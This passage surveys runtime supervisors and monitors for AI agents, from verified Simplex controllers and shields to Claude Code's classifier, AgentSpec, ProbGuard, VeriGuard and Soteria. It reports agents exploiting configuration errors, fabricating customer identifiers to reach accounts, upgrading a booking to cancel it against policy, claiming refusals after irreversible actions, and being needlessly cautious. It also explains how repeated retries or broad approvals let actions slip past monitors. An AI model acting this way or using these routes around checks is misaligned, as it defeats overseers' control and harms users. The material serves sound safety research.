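In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who had to approve each action approved 96 of the 238 actions they saw that went beyond the agent's task. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information, often because it showed a command without its effect. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code the script contains.

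In these studies, people review proposed actions, which is easier than taking over a half-finished job. The results still matter for handovers, because a person who approves whatever the agent proposes has returned control to the learned policy. Claude Code goes back to manual approval when its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Sessions with repeated blocks therefore rely on manual approval, which caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier in Anthropic's test. The blocks may put users on guard, unlike the testers, but Anthropic gives no figures for that situation.

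People seem to review more carefully when the question is bigger. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are probably about quality rather than safety, but they show that users read plans. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. The study suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action is recoverable. A supervisor could then ask only about actions that no automatic fallback can put right, if it can identify them.

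## What the proof leaves out: observation, repeated proposals and bypass

A supervisor that refers actions to a person only when no fallback could recover from them must first identify those actions. It must do so with an imperfect model and incomplete information, while the policy can keep submitting proposals. The safety proof assumes that the model is accurate, that the monitor has the information it needs and that every action passes through the check (premises 2, 4 and 6).

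### Four meanings of "verified"

When engineers call a supervisor verified, they may mean any of four things:

- The rule is consistent: in a model of the system, following the rule always keeps the system safe.
- The code follows the rule: the running program makes the same decisions as the rule on paper.
- The model matches the world.
- The rule expresses what people want.

Formal proof can establish that a rule is consistent and that code follows it. People still have to measure how well a model matches the world and judge whether the rule is the one they want.

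The NASA paper *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by Slagel, White and colleagues, verifies the Simplex rule without assuming anything about how the untrusted controller makes its decisions. It uses a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. In one example, a drone follows another along a line and brakes if the gap gets too small. While working on the proof, the researchers found that they had to limit the time between checks to the time the follower takes to brake from its top speed to its minimum speed. For a drone that flies at 5 to 15 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², the limit is five seconds.

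The proof also assumes that the leader's speed stays within a known range. If the leader suddenly stops and hovers, the follower slows only to its minimum speed and can fly into it.

Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026) verify the code of monitors in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*. NASA engineers write monitors in a language called Copilot, which translates each one into a C program. The researchers' tool proves that the C program raises the same alarms as the original for every possible input. When they tried it on Copilot's test examples, they found several bugs in the translation. One made the function that gives the sign of a number return 1 for zero, so a monitor using it to check an aircraft's climb rate would have treated level flight as a climb.

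NASA has flown drones with monitors checked this way, which warn of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The proof still assumes that the C compiler is correct, that the tool defines the two languages correctly, and that the code responding to an alarm doesn't corrupt the monitor's memory.

Scott and colleagues call a monitor "validated" if it enforces what people intended, but their tool doesn't check this. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Titolo and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier NASA project that starts with a plain-English requirement to stay at least 250 feet horizontally or 50 feet vertically from other aircraft. Software tools turn a structured version of this requirement into a logical formula and then into a monitor. If an engineer typed "and" instead of "or", the tools would produce a monitor that raised an alarm whenever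 an aircraft passed directly overhead, even a mile up. The tools also can't check whether 250 feet is enough.

People find such mistakes hard to spot. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether sets of formal rules would guarantee that a team of robots won a game of capture the flag without coming to harm. Participants chose the right answer out of three 45 percent of the time. They tended to approve the rules, so they did worst on the faulty ones. Presenting the rules in English or as a decision tree made no significant difference. The game was artificial and most participants knew little about formal methods, so engineers checking rules for their own system may do better.

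Language models can draft formal rules, but the drafts need checking too. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of language-model translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. *Soteria* (2026) describes an agent that makes a formally verified plan before using any tools. A language model helps write the rules, and people then check them against the written policy. If they miss an error, a plan could be proved to follow the rules and still violate the policy.

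### When the policy can try again

Many supervisors for agents estimate whether an action is acceptable, for example by asking a second language model, and are sometimes wrong. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that a low error rate per action may give little protection if the policy can keep making proposals. A bad action here is one the supervisor should not permit because it would break a rule or leave the fallback unable to keep the system safe.

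Suppose a checker wrongly admits 5 percent of bad actions and its errors are independent. If the policy submits ten bad actions, the checker admits at least one with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 0.40. With 50 bad actions, the probability is 0.92. A planner that tries something different after each rejection has the same effect, even if it isn't adversarial.

The increase depends on how the errors are related:

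| Bad actions submitted | Errors always occur together | Errors are independent | Errors never occur together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

Agents are routinely allowed to try again after a rejection. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) gave their agents up to three attempts per turn. If the verifier rejected all three, the system carried out the last one anyway. They did this to keep the experiment moving and counted any resulting violations, but in real use the same rule would let agents bypass the supervisor.

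Claude Code has a stricter limit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a blocked agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach, until it has been blocked three times in a row or 20 times in a session. If a checker misses 5 percent of bad proposals and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 14 percent for three bad proposals and 64 percent for 20. If retries were forbidden, a single mistaken block could end a long session.

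The errors of Claude Code's classifier are probably not independent. In most of the missed dangerous actions that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. If it misreads a user's request once, it will probably misread it again when the agent proposes something similar. Retries then add less risk than they would if the errors were independent, but only because the first bad proposal is already likely to get through.

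### Certifying the whole set

Wan and colleagues' remedy is for the supervisor to work out the whole set of permitted actions without relying on the policy's proposals. Its error rate is then the probability that this set contains any bad action at all. If that probability is 5 percent, 50 proposals are no riskier than one. The proof has two steps:

1. If the system carries out a bad proposal, that proposal was in the permitted set. The set therefore contained a bad action.
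2. If the set contains a bad action, a policy that knows the true state and the set can choose it.

So the probability that the worst possible policy gets a bad action through is exactly the probability that the set contains one. For its guarantee to cover every policy, a supervisor has to control this probability.

Over a whole run, the system can break a rule only if at least one of the permitted sets contained a bad action or the guarantee that engineers established in advance, including the one for the fallback, was wrong. If αₜ limits the first risk at step t and η limits the second, then over T steps

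probability of breaking a rule ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

This formula doesn't refer to the policy, so developers can replace the language model even in the middle of a run. If the set contains bad actions, the system may still stay safe because those actions happen to do no harm, but only by luck.

If there are 50 possible actions, the supervisor can test each one with an error rate of 0.1 percent, which keeps the chance of any error at or below 5 percent. This doesn't work for an agent that types commands, because its possible actions can't be listed this way. Wan and colleagues recommend putting all the uncertainty into an estimate of the system's state and then applying a fixed rule to that estimate.

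Suppose an agent pays bills from an account that also has card charges waiting to clear. The supervisor calculates, with 95 percent confidence, that at least $4,000 is available. It permits any payment up to that amount and lowers the limit after each one. If the estimate is right, the account can cover every permitted payment, however many the agent proposes. If the supervisor instead used a language model to judge each payment, every new proposal could add another chance of error.

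Every part of the supervisor's estimate has to be right at the same time. If a supervisor tracks 13 independent quantities and has a 95 percent chance of being right about each, it has only a 51 percent chance of being right about all of them. The estimate must also hold for any policy. A confidence level measured while one model runs the system may be wrong for a replacement model, which may take the system into situations that were rare before.

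### Errors over a long task

Each step brings a new permitted set and a new chance of error. If the chance is 0.1 percent per step and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. By then the sum in the formula above has reached 1, so it no longer guarantees anything.

The error rate per step would have to be 0.001 percent to keep the sum at 1 percent over 1,000 steps. It would take about 300,000 error-free trials to show this with 95 percent confidence.

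An error that lets a bad action through can also leave the fallback unable to keep the system safe, so Wan and colleagues can rely on the fallback in their proof only if all earlier permitted sets were sound.

These figures describe the worst possible policy. If a policy proposed a bad action at only 1 percent of steps, and the 0.1 percent error rate applied independently to each bad proposal, the chance of one getting through in 1,000 steps would be about 1 percent. That is a reasonable estimate for a well-behaved policy, but it relies on an assumption about the policy's behavior, and the supervisor was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

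A better way to avoid the buildup is to make one estimate that holds for the whole run. Suppose the only uncertainty about the account is how much people will withdraw by cashing old checks. If the supervisor sets aside enough to cover those checks with 99 percent confidence, this adds 1 percent to the total risk once, rather than at every payment. If the rule for permitting payments is fixed, there is no other statistical error to add.

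### Two situations that look alike

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) notes that a supervisor that refuses every action is safe but useless, while one that admits every action prevents nothing. Wan and colleagues prove that a supervisor can't do well at both blocking bad actions and admitting good ones when it can't tell apart two situations that need different decisions.

Take an action that is safe in one situation and bad in another. Let α be the probability that the supervisor permits it when it is bad, and β the probability that the supervisor refuses it when it is safe. Let δ measure how well the available evidence distinguishes the situations, from 0 if it looks the same in both to 1 if it always tells them apart. More exactly, δ is the largest difference between the two situations in the probability of any result the supervisor could look for. Then

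α + β + δ ≥ 1

The supervisor permits the action with probability 1 − β in the safe situation. This probability can be at most δ lower in the bad situation, so α is at least 1 − β − δ.

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to cancel a job on a shared computer cluster. The agent looks up the running jobs and then asks to delete job abc123. Anthropic explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the commands' output, so it can't tell whether the agent found that ID in the output or made it up. If the agent made it up, the deletion could cancel a colleague's job instead of the user's.

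If the evidence is the same in both cases, δ is 0, and a classifier that permits 90 percent of the correct deletions must also permit 90 percent of the mistaken ones. If δ were 0.5, that classifier would still have to permit at least 40 percent of the mistaken deletions. Keeping both error rates at 5 percent requires a δ of at least 0.9. A more intelligent classifier wouldn't help, because the limit applies to every way of using the same evidence.

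Anthropic deliberately hides the results from the classifier because a file or web page can contain instructions meant to manipulate it. Anthropic accepted that the classifier therefore can't trace where such details came from.

Wan and colleagues list three ways to deal with the ambiguity without accepting the risk:

1. Engineers can rule out the dangerous situation in advance. If the agent's account can delete only this user's jobs, a made-up number can't delete a colleague's.
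2. The supervisor can permit only actions that are safe in both situations. The agent could show the user the job's name and owner and ask whether to delete it.
3. If no proposed action is safe in both, the supervisor can switch to the fallback.

The supervisor can also look for better evidence, which raises δ. In Claude Code, the same command can send code to a team's private repository or make it public. Anthropic now has the classifier check whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the command runs. Anthropic also shows the classifier which changes are unsaved before a command that could discard them. But more checking doesn't help if every available observation is the same in both situations, or if the only observation that differs arrives after the decision.

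Better evidence lets the supervisor rule out more situations, so more actions are safe in all those that remain. If the supervisor permits only those actions, better observation mainly reduces unnecessary refusals. It doesn't make the permitted actions safer, provided that the true situation was always among those considered.

### Shields that track several possible states

Shields used this approach several years earlier. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes shields that keep a list of every state the system might be in. After each action and observation, the shield adds the states the system could have reached and removes those that don't fit the observation. It permits an action only if, whatever happens next, the agent will still have a safe way to continue.

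In the database example from the section on shields, suppose the supervisor restarts and loses its record of whether the latest snapshot is current. The database may be in S, where a migration is permitted, or in N, where it isn't. The shield therefore forbids the migration but lets the agent read, write or take a snapshot. If the agent takes a snapshot and receives confirmation that it worked, S is the only possible state, and the shield permits the migration.

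Carr and colleagues tested their shields in six small grid worlds, where agents had to avoid traps, patrolling robots or running out of fuel while seeing only part of their surroundings. One learning method broke a safety rule in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes without a shield, and in none with one. Telling the agent which states were possible wasn't enough on its own to keep it safe.

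The researchers also tried removing the shield after the first 1,000 episodes. When they removed it suddenly, the agent broke a rule in 1,867 training episodes on average. When they gradually made the shield intervene less often, the figure fell to 27, but the agent still wasn't completely safe.

As with other shields, the model must include everything that can happen. If a colleague can restore an old version of the database and the model omits this, the true state may not be on the shield's list. The number of possible lists also grows exponentially, since *n* states can form 2ⁿ sets. The shields for these small worlds took up to a few minutes to compute. One world, a six-by-six grid with a faster robot to evade, already had 4,232 states.

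### No way round the supervisor

All these guarantees assume that the system carries out only proposals in the permitted set, and that the policy has no other way to act. Wan and colleagues call this the no-bypass assumption. If an agent acts without a check at 1 percent of steps, and half of its unchecked actions are bad, it has at least a 0.5 percent chance of taking a bad action at each step, however carefully engineers have verified the supervisor.

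Developers have seen agents work round restrictions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that models exploited configuration errors in the company's test environments, though without compromising any outside system. A proof about the supervisor's code can't reveal such errors, because they lie in the accounts, network connections and permissions around it. Engineers have to inspect each installation, and again when it changes.

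Users create many of the gaps themselves. Shortly before automatic checking became the default in Claude Code, Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Many users had also approved classes of commands broad enough to run almost any program. Claude Code now ignores such approvals while automatic checking is on, because they would let commands skip the classifier. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of overly broad approvals can't be complete.

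A supervisor can also create a bypass by relying too much on the policy's output. Wan and colleagues give the example of a rule that skips the check when the policy reports high confidence, even though any policy can report that. The supervisor can safely use the policy's suggestions to narrow the permitted set, but it has to check any suggestion that would expand it. Similarly, Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations because they might lead it to approve something dangerous.

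Agents often act through several tools, and each tool may have its own supervisor. Wan and colleagues' proof covers only one supervisor, because the safety of an action through one tool can depend on what the agent has done through another. For example, one supervisor may permit an agent to read a confidential file, and another may permit it to send an email. To enforce Schneider's rule against sending a message after reading a file, the two supervisors need a shared record of the agent's actions.

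## Supervisors built for language-model agents

A language-model agent can affect the world only when the software around it carries out a tool call. Most designers therefore place the supervisor at that point, where it can pause a call, check it against rules and decide what happens next. The main difficulties are getting the rules right and finding something useful to do after blocking a call.

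### Rules for single actions

In the simplest approach, engineers write the rules by hand. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for this. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. Suppose a user often asks an agent to send money to Bob, the user's son. A rule can trigger on every transfer, check whether the recipient is a verified family member, and ask the user to confirm if not. Transfers to the son then go through without delay, while a transfer to a new colleague also called Bob needs the user's confirmation.

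AgentSpec can respond by stopping the run, asking the user, carrying out an action chosen in advance, or telling the agent which rule it broke and letting it reconsider. The checks are ordinary Python functions, with no proofs about their behavior.

In one test, researchers gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories and wrote a rule for each category. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Of the 89 unflagged programs, 58 came from two categories in which the agent had not written the faulty code it was asked for. Excluding those 58, the rules flagged 91 percent. The researchers then acted as the user, examined the flagged programs and allowed 58 of them as harmless. The fallback in this test was therefore review by experts who were looking for danger, whereas Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

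The rules also worked well in a simulated household. With them, a robot completed none of the hazardous tasks, down from as many as 79 percent in a category without them. Its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. One rule ended the run whenever the robot was about to pour liquid onto something that shouldn't get wet, such as a laptop. Ending the run is enough in a simulation, but a real robot would still be holding the liquid.

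Each check took less than three milliseconds, while the agents' runs averaged 10 to 25 seconds. Writing the rules takes much more effort than running them, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write them. In the household setting, 96 percent of the cases that o1's rules blocked were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71 percent of the hazards. The hand-written rules prevented violations in all eight driving scenarios, and o1's rules did so in five.

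One of o1's driving rules made the car stop suddenly if an obstacle was within five meters. The car in the earlier examples, which brakes at 5 m/s², can stop in five meters only if it is going slower than about 7 m/s. The rule uses the same distance at every speed, whereas a recoverable set would account for speed.

### Predicting what the agent will do

Some dangers develop over several steps. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that is boiling water when its owner asks it to fetch a package. The robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Walking out does not break this rule, but it may lead to a violation.

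ProbGuard, first released as Pro2Guard, estimates this risk from recordings of earlier runs. Engineers choose a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state, and a program counts how often one state follows another. In the paper's example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of those cases, which gives a probability of about 17 percent.

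While the agent runs, the supervisor uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. The supervisor intervenes if this chance is below a threshold, for example if the chance is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9.

This calculation predicts what the agent will probably do, whereas recoverability depends on what the fallback can still do. A robot that often forgets the stove may score poorly even when the supervisor could easily turn the stove off, and a careful driver on an icy road may score well even when the brakes could no longer prevent a crash.

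The Simplex proof covers any policy, so it still holds when developers replace the agent. *PROBGUARD* describes its framework as policy-agnostic because it can monitor any agent whose states it can observe, but the household probabilities came from an agent running GPT-4o-mini. A different model may behave differently in the same kitchen, so engineers would need new recordings.

The method guarantees that, with enough recordings, the estimated chance of staying safe is within a chosen error of the true one, at a chosen level of confidence. For driving, the researchers used 30 recordings per scenario, which they acknowledge is far too few for that guarantee. Estimates in an earlier version of the paper show how rough the results can be. The probability of an eventual collision was 47 percent for a slow car with no priority vehicle or pedestrian ahead, and 57 percent for a faster car approaching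 a vehicle with right of way.

ProbGuard gave a warning before every violation in seven driving scenarios. At the loosest threshold, which raised no false alarms, the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation. In three scenarios they came less than a second before, whereas the car in the earlier examples needs four seconds to stop from 20 m/s. The strictest threshold gave up to 38.66 seconds of warning, but still only 0.77 seconds in one scenario. Each check took about 100 milliseconds, as long as one of the car's control cycles.

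For household agents, the checks took less than 50 milliseconds. The usual response is to add a warning to the agent's prompt, which the agent can ignore. The warnings reduced unsafe behavior by 65 percent and kept 80 percent of the task completion achieved without a monitor. The strictest version halted the agent instead and reduced unsafe behavior by 94 percent, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

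### Verified code with unverified inputs

Engineers can also verify the monitor's code. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) starts from a request in plain English, such as that an agent must not email anyone outside the company. A language model writes a Python function to enforce the request, along with formal conditions that the function must meet. The system prompts the user to clarify ambiguities and tests the function. A program verifier then tries to prove that the function meets the conditions. If the proof fails, the model revises its work and the verifier tries again.

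The proof can't show that the conditions match the request, so the user has to check them.

The function also needs correct information about each action. VeriGuard gets this from another language model, which reads the agent's text and fills in the function's inputs. One prompt gives the example of a request to email two people, one identified by an address and the other only by name. The sample answer contains an address for both, although the second is not in the request. If the model filled in a company address but the agent sent the email elsewhere, the verified function would approve it. Reading the recipients directly from the call to the email tool would avoid this problem.

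Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard against attacks such as malicious instructions hidden in tool results. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defense, 51.9 percent of attacks succeeded on average, and the agents completed 42.1 percent of their tasks. With VeriGuard, no attack succeeded and the agents completed 63.3 percent of their tasks.

The proof may have contributed little to this result. A simpler defense, which asked a language model whether each action complied with the policy, also stopped every attack, though agents using it completed only 40.2 percent of their tasks. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before they added formal verification. The experiment is therefore better evidence for turning rules into code than for proving that code correct. The overhead includes a language-model call to fill in the function's inputs.

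### Checking a plan, then each call

Some rules connect several actions. An airline may require an agent to confirm, before cancelling a reservation, that the customer hasn't flown any part of the trip. *Soteria* describes a supervisor that checks the agent's plan against such rules and then checks each call.

Suppose a customer asks to cancel reservation RES123. The airline requires a check for whether any of the flights have already been flown, and allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. Its other grounds for cancellation don't apply here.

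1. A language model writes a plan as a short program. The program looks up the reservation, calculates the time since booking, and cancels if it is 24 hours or less. Otherwise it refuses.
2. A program verifier called Dafny tries to prove that, on every path through the plan, a successful check for flown flights comes before any cancellation. The plan has no such check, so the proof fails. The model receives the error and adds the missing step.
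3. The new plan passes. Dafny also proves that every tool receives valid inputs and that the plan never reaches a point where it has no next step.
4. The agent starts work with the plan as a guide. It looks up the reservation but then skips ahead and calls the cancellation tool.
5. The monitor adds the proposed call to its record of completed calls and tests the rules on the result. There is no check for flown flights, so the monitor blocks the call and tells the agent what is missing.
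6. The agent runs the check and calculates the time since booking. Both results allow the cancellation, so the monitor approves the call when the agent proposes it again.
7. The monitor compares the tool's reply with a formal description of what the tool should do. If the reply doesn't show the reservation as canceled, the monitor ends the run, because the proof relied on that description.

If the customer had already flown, the agent would have to refuse and leave the reservation unchanged.

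The rule requires the check to come before the cancellation but doesn't limit how long before, so the customer could board a flight in between. Tool failures are another weakness. After a timeout, the supervisor passes the error to the agent, which can try again and may duplicate the action, as in Li's experiments.

*Soteria* tested the design with four language models on 207 tasks in airline service, online retail, and work with files and documents. It recorded no rule violations. This result is partly expected, because the monitor blocks the same violations that the test counts, and the researchers corrected some rules while auditing the results.

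With the supervisor, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88 percent of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 52 percent without a supervisor and 56 percent with the best competing one. In retail, the figure was 90 percent, compared with 47 percent without a supervisor. Much of the retail gain came because the plan specified when to act. On its own, Opus was often too cautious and passed the customer to a person after collecting all the information it needed to make the change.

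The advantage was smaller in other tests. Opus completed 18.6 percent of file and document tasks without a violation, up from 11.6 percent. Without a supervisor, it had completed 30.2 percent, counting those with violations. The researchers also repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer planning attempts. Soteria averaged 50.8 percent and AgentSpec 48.0 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

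Planning raises the cost of conversations because the agent needs a new plan after each message from the customer. An airline task with Opus cost $0.80 on average, up from $0.32. The file and document tasks needed only one plan each, and their average cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43 because the agent wasted fewer steps. The monitor added almost no delay.

Soteria can also plan for rules that a monitor can't enforce by blocking, such as "after writing a file, read it back." Dafny proves that every successful path through the plan includes the required follow-up step. But in the usual mode the agent can leave the plan, and then only a final check would show that it never read the file. A strict mode permits only the steps in the plan, so it also blocks harmless extras, such as looking up a second reservation when the customer asks.

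### Recovering from a block

Miculicich and colleagues compared several responses to a violation, using Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Response | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the whole action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Halt only the suspicious tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Halt the call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

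Halting the call stops the attack, but without an explanation the agent has no direction for how to continue. An explanation alone leaves the agent free to carry out the attack. Combining the two did best on both measures.

Agents don't always make good use of an explanation. Sah and colleagues ran 2,970 simulated customer-service conversations with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In one version, the software carried out every tool call immediately. In another, the same language model also planned each step and checked each call against the written policy. The researchers counted a success as safe only if the agent broke no rule.

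| Model and domain | Success without checker | Safe success without checker | Success with checker | Safe success with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The checker hardly changed how often the agents succeeded, and most successes were still unsafe. Yet in retail, the GPT-OSS-20B checker intercepted 94 percent of the proposals that broke a rule. Detection was only part of the problem, because after nearly 85 percent of interventions the agent failed to find a safe alternative and either repeated itself or stalled.

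Planning and checking used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the pieces of text a language model processes. The researchers call this extra computing a "verifier tax".

The most common violation was making up information. In one conversation, a customer didn't want to give personal details, so the agent searched for a "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345. The tool accepted this, and the agent gained access to an account without verifying the customer. Sah and colleagues suggest that an ordinary program check that every identifier appeared in an earlier tool result. Soteria already has such rules. One requires a refund amount to come from a reservation the agent has looked up.

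The experiments varied how many turns the agent could take, not how long the tasks were, although the study's title refers to "horizon dependent" trade-offs. On airline tasks without a checker, GLM-4-9B's success rate rose from 14.7 percent after ten turns to 28.7 percent after 30, while GPT-OSS-20B made no further progress after 15. In a separate retail test, raising GPT-OSS-20B's limit from 15 turns to 30 increased its success rate from 3.2 to 5.2 percent. Raising the limit to 80 added nothing, and safe success stayed near zero, so more turns alone did not help this model recover.

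Across both models, agents with a planner and checker also succeeded less often in runs with rejections or tool errors. They succeeded in 21.3 percent of runs with neither, 18.7 percent with rejections alone, 13.1 percent with tool errors alone and 7.7 percent with both. These figures don't prove that the rejections or errors caused the failures, because longer tasks give more opportunities for both and harder tasks may cause more of them.

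Both models were small, and stronger ones may recover better. Opus did much better with Soteria on a newer version of the same benchmark, but it also had a verified plan to follow. The results can't show how much of the difference came from the model rather than the plan.

### A robot with a stable posture

The classical pattern fits much better when a language model commands a robot. The model can choose where the robot goes and what it picks up, and a verified program called a runtime enforcer checks the resulting movements. The enforcer can predict where a movement will lead because engineers can measure the robot's weight, joint limits and braking strength. Engineers also know at least one posture that the robot can hold, such as standing still with both feet on the floor.

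The known dynamics provide an accurate model, and the stable posture gives the fallback a safe state to end in. These two premises are the hardest to meet for an agent working with files and accounts.

Suppose a wheeled robot moves at up to 1 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², so it needs at most 0.25 m to stop. If the enforcer checks 100 times a second, the robot moves at most another centimeter between checks. These distances stay the same even if the language model takes several seconds to choose its next command or chooses a dangerous one.

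A walking robot would fall if the enforcer cut the power, so the enforcer must permit only movements from which the robot can reach a stable stance, as in Bastani's design. The enforcer must also account for slippery floors and heavy loads, which can make the model wrong, and for people walking into the robot's path.

### Intent, environment and physical feasibility

A robot can avoid every fall and collision and still pour water onto a laptop. The same arm movement would be fine over a houseplant, and an enforcer that receives only joint positions can't tell the two cases apart. Wan and colleagues' argument about situations that look alike implies that no amount of reasoning would let the enforcer permit one and block the other.

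Using several layers of supervision makes sense because a layer with only one kind of evidence can't make all the necessary checks. One layer checks whether the action is what the user intended, which the conversation may reveal. Another uses cameras and databases to check whether the action is safe in the present environment. A third uses a model of the robot's motion to check whether the robot can physically carry it out.

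The agent supervisors broadly support this argument. AgentSpec's rule about pouring uses information about the environment. Its rule about transfers prompts the user, because the supervisor can't determine which Bob the user meant. The driving rules set following and stopping distances, but they come without a proof that the car can always stop in time. ProbGuard's model includes only the facts that engineers chose for it, and VeriGuard depends on a language model's interpretation of the situation.

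Soteria's airline tests include a workaround that violates the policy's intent and that formal rules may miss. An agent without a supervisor upgraded a customer's reservation to business class, apparently because the airline allows business-class reservations to be canceled, and then canceled it. The policy did not permit this. Soteria's cancellation rules require the check for flown flights and accept a business-class cabin as grounds for canceling, so an agent that ran the check, upgraded the reservation and looked it up again would satisfy both conditions.

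A single program could make all three checks if it had all the necessary evidence. If separate layers make them, those layers still need a common fallback. For example, a walking robot will fall if the layer that checks intent responds to every problem by freezing it in midstep.

### Which designs are Simplex or shields

The four agent supervisors differ in what they prove and what they take for granted:

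| System | What it checks | What the proof covers | Where the rules come from | After a block | Main untested premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | actions and events that trigger a rule | no proof | engineers or a language model | stop, ask, act or reconsider | the rules describe danger accurately, and the response works |
| ProbGuard | the agent's likely future | the error in the estimated risk, given enough recordings | engineers choose the facts and unsafe states; recordings supply the probabilities | warn or halt | the model is accurate, and the response works in time |
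| VeriGuard | each action | the code meets its formal conditions | a language model, from the user's request | halt the call, ask for a new plan, or both | the monitor sees the action correctly, and halting is safe |
| Soteria | the plan, then each call | the plan follows the rules if the tools behave as described | a language model, with human review | follow the plan or find another route | the tool descriptions are accurate, facts stay current, and refusing is safe |

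All four also assume a recoverable start and no way round the supervisor.

The robot enforcer is essentially a Simplex design. It predicts the result of a command and keeps the robot in states from which a verified fallback can take over. Pandya and colleagues' guardrail has a similar structure, but nobody has verified its learned monitor and fallback.

Soteria is a shield only for rules about the agent's own calls. If the calls so far comply with such a rule, refusing the next one leaves the record unchanged, so the record still complies. Refusal is therefore a fallback that always works for these rules, and the induction proof applies. The monitor keeps the record itself, so it needs little outside information. AgentSpec and VeriGuard could give the same guarantee for these rules if they read the calls directly and their checks were correct.

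The guarantee doesn't extend to the world outside the record. Refusing to call a payment tool never violates a rule about which checks must come before a payment, but it may leave a promised refund unpaid. In both Soteria's strict mode and the stored backup plans of Mehmood and colleagues, a verified checker approves a plan from an unverified planner. However, the plans of Mehmood and colleagues must end in a state where the system can safely remain. Soteria proves that its plans follow the rules, but this doesn't show that the customer's affairs can safely stay as the plan leaves them.

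As tested, the other agent supervisors are filters. VeriGuard is a filter with verified code. AgentSpec could support a Simplex design if engineers supplied a verified fallback and proved that each rule triggered early enough, but the tested rules had no such proofs. ProbGuard's halting version is a predictive filter, while its warnings are only advisory. Sah and colleagues' checker is a filter that stops blocking after three rejections.

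## Irreversible actions

If an agent deletes a database that has no backup, blocking its next call does not restore the data. The supervisor could have prevented the loss only by stopping the command before it ran. Agents that work with files, accounts and other people can take many irreversible actions, so their supervisors depend much more on judging each action correctly in advance.

### Only one chance to judge

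Suppose the car is 80 m from the wall, and a faulty reading leads its supervisor to let the policy hold the speed at 20 m/s. At the next check, half a second later, the car is still 70 m away and needs only 40 m to stop. The error has reduced the margin by 10 m, and the next reading can correct it. To reach the wall, the car would first have to pass through states in which the supervisor could still detect the danger and brake.

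A single command from an agent can delete a database's entire recovery history, with no intermediate state for a monitor to observe. If one action can take the system out of the recoverable set, a monitor that reacts to observed states cannot prevent the loss, however often it checks.

When an action is irreversible, errors in the supervisor's model also show up only after the damage is done. A supervisor that detects weaker brakes than expected in a car can start braking earlier from then on, but one that wrongly models a delete command as sparing the backups has no evidence of the error until the backups are gone.

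Suppose the check before each call misses 5 percent of bad calls. If the calls are reversible and someone undoes 90 percent of the missed ones in time, 0.5 percent of bad calls do lasting harm. If the calls are irreversible, all 5 percent do lasting harm.

*AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents recognize when not to act, describes agents that take irreversible actions and then claim to have refused. A monitor that read only the final answer would record these cases as refusals, so the benchmark also checks the tool calls.

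### What makes an action reversible

Automated planning is the study of how programs find sequences of actions that reach a goal. In this field, Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, call an action reversible if there is a way to undo all its effects. The action is uniformly reversible if the same sequence of further actions undoes it from every starting state. If a(s) is the state after action a, and π is the undoing sequence, then

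π(a(s)) = s for every starting state s in a chosen set

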